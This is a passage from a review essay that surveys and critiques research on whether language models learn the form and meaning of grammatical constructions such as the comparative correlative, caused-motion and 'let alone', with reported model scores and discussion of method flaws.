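Two other studies tested more capable models on the comparative correlative, but only as part of a larger set of constructions. In *Beyond Memorization*, Scivetti, Torgbi and colleagues (2025) asked models whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Their 435 items covered eight constructions and included sentences such as "The more I studied, the less I understood". GPT-4o was right on 88% of the items and OpenAI's o1 on 90%, which was also the human score. GPT-4o reached 96% when it was given three worked examples first.

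Bonial, Pellegrin and colleagues (2025), in *From Form to Function*, obtained similar results with ten constructions and hand-written items. GPT-4o scored 89%, or 94% with examples. They warn that a model can sometimes find the answer without using the construction. For instance, the word "frantically" is enough to show that people who "frantically scrambled" to the back of a submarine were not calm.

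Given these scores, GPT-4o and o1 were probably better than BERT at using constructional meaning, but the scores can't show how either model handles the comparative correlative without the shortcuts. GPT-5 appears to be the newest model tested on this construction. The obvious next test would make the second name the right answer in some items and include a matching set of items with plain "if". No published study seems to have run this test on GPT-5 or its successors.

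## What does the position paper claim for construction grammar, and what has held up?

In *Construction Grammar Provides Unique Insight into Neural Language Models* (Weissweiler, He and colleagues, 2023), Weissweiler, Schütze and four researchers at Carnegie Mellon argued that the comparative correlative was one example of a wider gap in how researchers test language models. They surveyed the few existing studies of constructions, explained why standard tests reveal little about them, and suggested two reasons why models might be unable to learn what constructions mean.

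### Three reasons to test models on constructions

Their main reason is that language is full of constructions. Weissweiler, He and colleagues take the practical view that a language model's purpose is to predict words as well as possible. They don't require it to work the way people do, or to "think" in terms of constructions. But people attach meanings to patterns of several words, often with open slots, and to match people, a model has to recognise these patterns, retrieve their meanings and apply them in context. The researchers therefore see "no way around learning constructions".

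This argument is stronger for form than for meaning. A model that doesn't know the form of the comparative correlative will fail to predict its second "the". It is less clear whether the model also has to know the meaning, and the researchers suggest later in the paper that it may not.

They also point out that applied systems make mistakes with constructions. They gave the translation service DeepL the sentence "She sneezed the foam off her cappuccino". According to them, the German, Italian and Turkish versions all meant something like "She sneezed her cappuccino's foam", which omits that the foam left the cup. The Russian version conveyed the movement but not that the sneeze caused it.

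One sentence can't show how often a system fails, and the Turkish example also has a problem. The sentence in the DeepL column means roughly "By sneezing, she sent her cappuccino's foam flying", which keeps both the sneeze and the movement. The translation labelled as the reference loses the movement. Either the columns are swapped or DeepL did better than the human translator.

The remaining reason concerns debates in linguistics about whether language models could serve as models of human language. These debates relied mostly on tests from generative grammar, and Weissweiler, He and colleagues wanted other theories represented. Their request is reasonable whichever theory is right, because tests drawn from a single theory tend to leave out what that theory treats as peripheral.

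### Why the existing tests fell short

One of several existing ways to look for grammar in a model is to compare a word's embeddings in different contexts. This can show that the embedding differs between two constructions that look alike, but not whether the model represents where the construction begins and ends, or which words can fill its slots.

Another method looks for links between pairs of words, such as a verb and its object. This suits theories that treat a sentence as a tree of such pairs, each with a head and a dependent. But "thirty miles an hour" has no obvious head, and other constructions have three or more parts that belong together. Nobody had worked out what kind of link inside a model would count as evidence for these. The third standard method uses minimal pairs, which don't exist for many constructions, as the 2022 study had already found.

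Later work has closed part of this gap. Rozner and colleagues hid a word and looked at the model's replacements. This method needs no minimal pairs and shows directly which words a model accepts in a slot.

Studies designed for constructions had a different problem. Their results are hard to combine because each counted something different as evidence. In 2020, Harish Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues asked whether BERT could tell if two sentences contain the same construction. It was right about 85% of the time after 500 training examples, but a program had picked out the constructions and no linguist had checked them. Bai Li and colleagues (2022) tested whether models group sentences by construction or by verb, and found that models trained on more text relied more on the construction, as people do when their English is better. In the same year, Yu-Hsiang Tseng and colleagues tested whether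 models predict the fixed words of Chinese constructions more easily than the words in their open slots. The fourth study was the one on the comparative correlative. All four suggested that models learn something about form.

Weissweiler, He and colleagues concluded that only the 2022 study had investigated meaning, but their own summary of Li's work suggests otherwise. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues put unrelated verbs into constructions and found that each verb's embedding moved towards that of a verb typical of the construction. This is indirect evidence that the construction contributes some meaning, and the survey's conclusions should have given it more weight.

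The researchers also blamed slow progress on a lack of data. There was no common list of constructions, no agreed way to write down their meanings, and hardly any text with constructions marked. They followed the example of Universal Dependencies, which labels grammatical relations the same way across many languages. They proposed making the existing national inventories accessible, agreeing on a notation for forms, and eventually linking constructions with similar meanings across languages.

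Weissweiler, Böbel and colleagues (2024) began to carry out the 2023 proposal in *UCxn*. They wrote search patterns to find five families of constructions, including questions, conditionals and phrases like "day to day", in Universal Dependencies data for ten languages. They defined most of the families by function, so an English question that moves "what" to the front has the same label as a Coptic one that leaves the question word in place. The five families do not include the comparative correlative, and the labels have no formal description of meaning, so the most ambitious part of the proposal had not yet been done.

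### Why meaning might be out of reach

Weissweiler, He and colleagues offered two explanations of the failure on meaning, in case better tests confirmed it. One concerns where a model stores meaning. It can store the meaning of "banana" in the embedding with which the word enters the first layer, and even an idiom has particular words to which a meaning can attach. But almost any words can fill the pattern of "She sneezed the foam off her cappuccino", so the pattern's meaning can't be stored with particular words. It would have to be stored in the weights, the parameters with which the layers process embeddings, and the researchers suspected that the weights might be unable to store such meanings at all.

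They give little reason for this suspicion. Layers already respond to patterns as well as to particular words, for example when they link a verb to its subject. A layer that detected the caused-motion pattern could in principle update the embedding of "foam" to include the information that the foam moves.

The other explanation is that a model may never learn the construction's meaning because predicting words rarely requires it. A model can fill the gap in "the more, the ___" with a comparative without having learned that the construction means one thing depends on another. Weissweiler, He and colleagues suggested that further training on a task that requires meaning might help, though it might also distort what the test measures.

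This explanation covers only the words inside the construction, but the words after it often depend on its meaning. Someone who writes "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one" is unlikely to add that huge rocks are easier to lift. Some knowledge of meaning therefore helps a model predict text, but only occasionally, so one would expect models to learn it eventually, but late.

### From "so happy that I cried" to "let alone"

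At first, results from newer models seemed to justify the pessimism. In *Constructions Are So Difficult...*, Zhou, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on sentences such as "I was so happy that I cried" and "I was so happy that I was freed". The second implies "I was happy that I was freed", but the first doesn't imply "I was happy that I cried", because the happiness caused the crying. When asked whether the version without "so" follows, the models were right on less than 10% of sentences like the "cried" example and about 90% of the others.

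A model that always says yes would get nearly the same scores. Zhou and colleagues noticed this bias and tried other questions, with similar results. When they asked whether the first part of the sentence causes the second, GPT-4 was right on 84% of the "cried" type, where the answer is yes, and 9% of the "freed" type, where it is no. They report no human scores, and some people might accept "I was happy that I cried". All three models are long out of date. Since Rozner and colleagues could separate the causal sentences from the rest using only RoBERTa's predictions for "so", the questions were probably part of the problem.

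In May 2026, Wesley Scivetti, Ethan Wilcox, Weissweiler and two colleagues published *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax*, which tests models on "let alone", "much less", "not to mention" and "never mind". In "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one", the construction places the huge rock further along a scale than the tiny one, which implies that the tiny one is easier to lift. The test compares the probabilities of two continuations rather than asking the models questions. One continuation says that lifting the tiny rock is easier than lifting the huge one, and the other says that it is harder.

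A model could get this right just by knowing about rocks. The researchers therefore put the same continuations after a control sentence, "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, or a huge one", which doesn't imply a scale. For each opening sentence $S$, they calculated how strongly the model prefers the right continuation:

$$\Delta(S) = \log P(\text{easier} \mid S) - \log P(\text{harder} \mid S)$$

The model passes if $\Delta$ is larger after "let alone" than after "or". For example, it passes if it gives the "easier" sentence twice the probability of the "harder" one after "or" and four times the probability after "let alone", because the construction has shifted its prediction in the right direction. Guessing would score 50%. Even a small shift in that direction counts, so a high score shows that the construction consistently influences the model, but not that the model is confident of the conclusion.

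The researchers tested 36 models with between 68 million and 13 billion parameters. They also tested form, using changes that are acceptable with an ordinary conjunction but not with "let alone", as in "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone I couldn't lift a huge one". These are some of the average scores for the four phrases, in per cent (Ettin is a family of small open models trained on two trillion tokens):

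| Model | Parameters | Form | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 335 million | 69.4 | 49.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 87.7 | 66.9 |
| OPT-125M | 125 million | 98.4 | 50.9 |
| OPT-6.7b | 6.7 billion | 97.0 | 63.1 |
| Ettin, masked | 400 million | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| Ettin, masked | 1 billion | 91.9 | 71.9 |
| Pythia-70m | 70 million | 95.7 | 51.1 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 1.4 billion | 96.7 | 56.9 |
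| Pythia-12b | 12 billion | 96.3 | 96.5 |

Most models well below 400 million parameters were near chance on meaning. Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues describe models above this size as "broadly successful", which overstates their results. Of the 18 models with at least 400 million parameters, seven averaged 80% or more, but eight stayed below 70%, including the largest, a 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2.

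The form test is flawed too, because it treats all four phrases as unacceptable in positive sentences. This is true of "let alone" but not of "not to mention", which the paper's own title uses in a positive sentence.

The researchers also tested Pythia-12b at 19 stages of its training. Its form scores peaked much earlier than its meaning scores. Gains in meaning correlated moderately (0.48) with gains on a test of physical relations, but almost not at all with gains in form. By the end of training, "let alone" also shifted the model's predictions in the right direction in odd sentences such as "I couldn't lift a huge rock, let alone a tiny one", so the predictions weren't based only on what it had learned about rocks.

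According to the study, every model trained on as much text as a child encounters failed on meaning. However, its list of 36 models includes none trained on so little text, and the smallest training set has about 3 billion tokens. Other results support the claim better. Small models trained on child-sized amounts of text were near chance on CxMP, and a 2025 study by Scivetti and others found that a 125-million-parameter model trained on 100 million tokens had learned the form of "let alone" but not its meaning. Even that failure may be due to the model's size rather than the amount of training text, because OPT-125M, which has the same design but learned from 180 billion tokens, was also at chance.

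These results rule out the strong version of the training explanation, because Pythia-12b learned the meaning of "let alone" from next-word prediction alone. A weaker version, that prediction teaches form quickly and meaning slowly, fits the results well. "Let alone" occurs about 2,900 times per billion tokens in Pythia's training text, so the model encountered it roughly 750,000 times. At that rate, 100 million tokens would contain about 290 examples.

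The study provides less evidence about storage, because "let alone" is a fixed phrase and a model could attach the meaning to those two words, as it might with an idiom.

### Patterns with no fixed words

The caused-motion construction is a better test of storage because it has no fixed words. For *Hybrid Human-LLM Corpus Construction and LLM Evaluation for the Caused-Motion Construction* (2025), Weissweiler, Köksal and Schütze collected 500 examples from Reddit, including "I just wept a single tear into my beard". Software selected sentences with the right structure, a language model filtered most of them, and the researchers checked the results by hand.

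They then asked 13 models whether the object in each sentence was moving, and asked again with the verb changed to "throw". A model that answers yes only for "throw" has presumably missed the movement that the construction adds. Most models did poorly, but the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 answered correctly about 90% of the time.

This is limited evidence against the storage explanation because Weissweiler, Köksal and Schütze scored only yes as correct. A model inclined to agree would therefore appear to understand. The version of Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters did almost as well as the largest, which the researchers couldn't explain, but a tendency to say yes would explain it. They could have checked for this by including sentences with the same structure in which nothing moves, such as "I would take that into account".

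In *Evaluating CxG Generalisation in LLMs via Construction-Based NLI Fine Tuning*, Mackintosh, Tayyar Madabushi and Bonial (2025) tried the remedy suggested in 2023, further training on meaning. They generated thousands of sentences for eight constructions and paired each sentence with statements that follow from it, contradict it or do neither. Training on these pairs improved Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters from 57% to 66% on hand-written items, and a Mistral model of similar size from 49% to 63%.

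The training helped much less with sentences that look alike but differ in meaning. "She hammered the metal flat" means that the hammering made the metal flat, but burying scholars alive does not make them alive. On a test with such contrasts, Llama's score rose from 33% (chance) to 39%, and Mistral's from 36% to 37%. People scored 83% in earlier work.

Mackintosh and colleagues conclude that models won't acquire constructional meanings that transfer to new cases without changes to their architecture or training. Their data can't support such a broad conclusion. They checked 100 of their training examples and found that many were trivial, with the right answer nearly repeating the original sentence. A model could learn to solve these without learning much about the constructions. GPT-4o, which they didn't train further, scored 64% on the lookalikes, well below the human score but well above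 chance. The storage explanation is therefore doubtful even for patterns without fixed words.

### Constructions instead of rules

In *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules*, Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025) argue that in tests of this kind, researchers too often assume that speakers apply general rules to words, and then mark a model wrong for departing from those rules. But people often depart from them too. By rule, "green" plus a noun should mean something that is green, but green tea is closer to yellow. Similarly, "Orange is the new black" doesn't mean the same as "Black is the old orange".

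They recommend test sentences taken or adapted from real text, in varied contexts, with human ratings of how natural they are. Some evidence suggests that the ratings matter. When Vittoria Dentella and colleagues scored models against fixed labels, grammatical or ungrammatical, the models did poorly. Jennifer Hu, Mahowald and colleagues then compared the models' probabilities with people's judgements from the same study and found a strong correlation.

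Some of Weissweiler's own earlier work doesn't meet this standard. The 2022 items fill a template with adjectives and names, and rely on a general statement applying to anyone. Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg say that one type of test may underestimate models, yet they cite the result of such a test, by Zhou and colleagues, as evidence of failure.

Their argument sometimes goes too far. One rule they criticise is that if X is more Y than Z, then Z is less Y than X. They object that "Anne is more cheerful than careful" doesn't imply that careful is less cheerful than Anne. But the rule is about comparing two people or things, and "careful" is neither. They accept that some constructions behave like rules, so the dispute is partly about how many do.

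The argument also doesn't excuse every failure. Oba and Sugawara's annotators agreed almost unanimously on what follows from a comparative correlative, so a model that misses this inference lacks something English speakers know, whether or not they know it as a rule.

No direct reply to the 2025 paper seems to have appeared. The nearest debate is about an article by Richard Futrell and Mahowald on what linguists can learn from language models. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) responds to commentators, some of whom doubt that a statistical model trained on strings of words can represent grammar. Futrell and Mahowald reply that it can, and they are more open to rules than Mahowald was when writing with Weissweiler and Goldberg. They say networks may learn the structures generative linguists describe, and want researchers to test this. Still, they think the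 models' success favours theories in which people learn language from patterns of use, since the models came out of that tradition.

Futrell and Mahowald also argue that a linguistic theory can describe real patterns in how people speak even if no single mechanism in a brain or a network corresponds to it. If they are right, rules could still be a good description of English even if researchers found none inside a language model.
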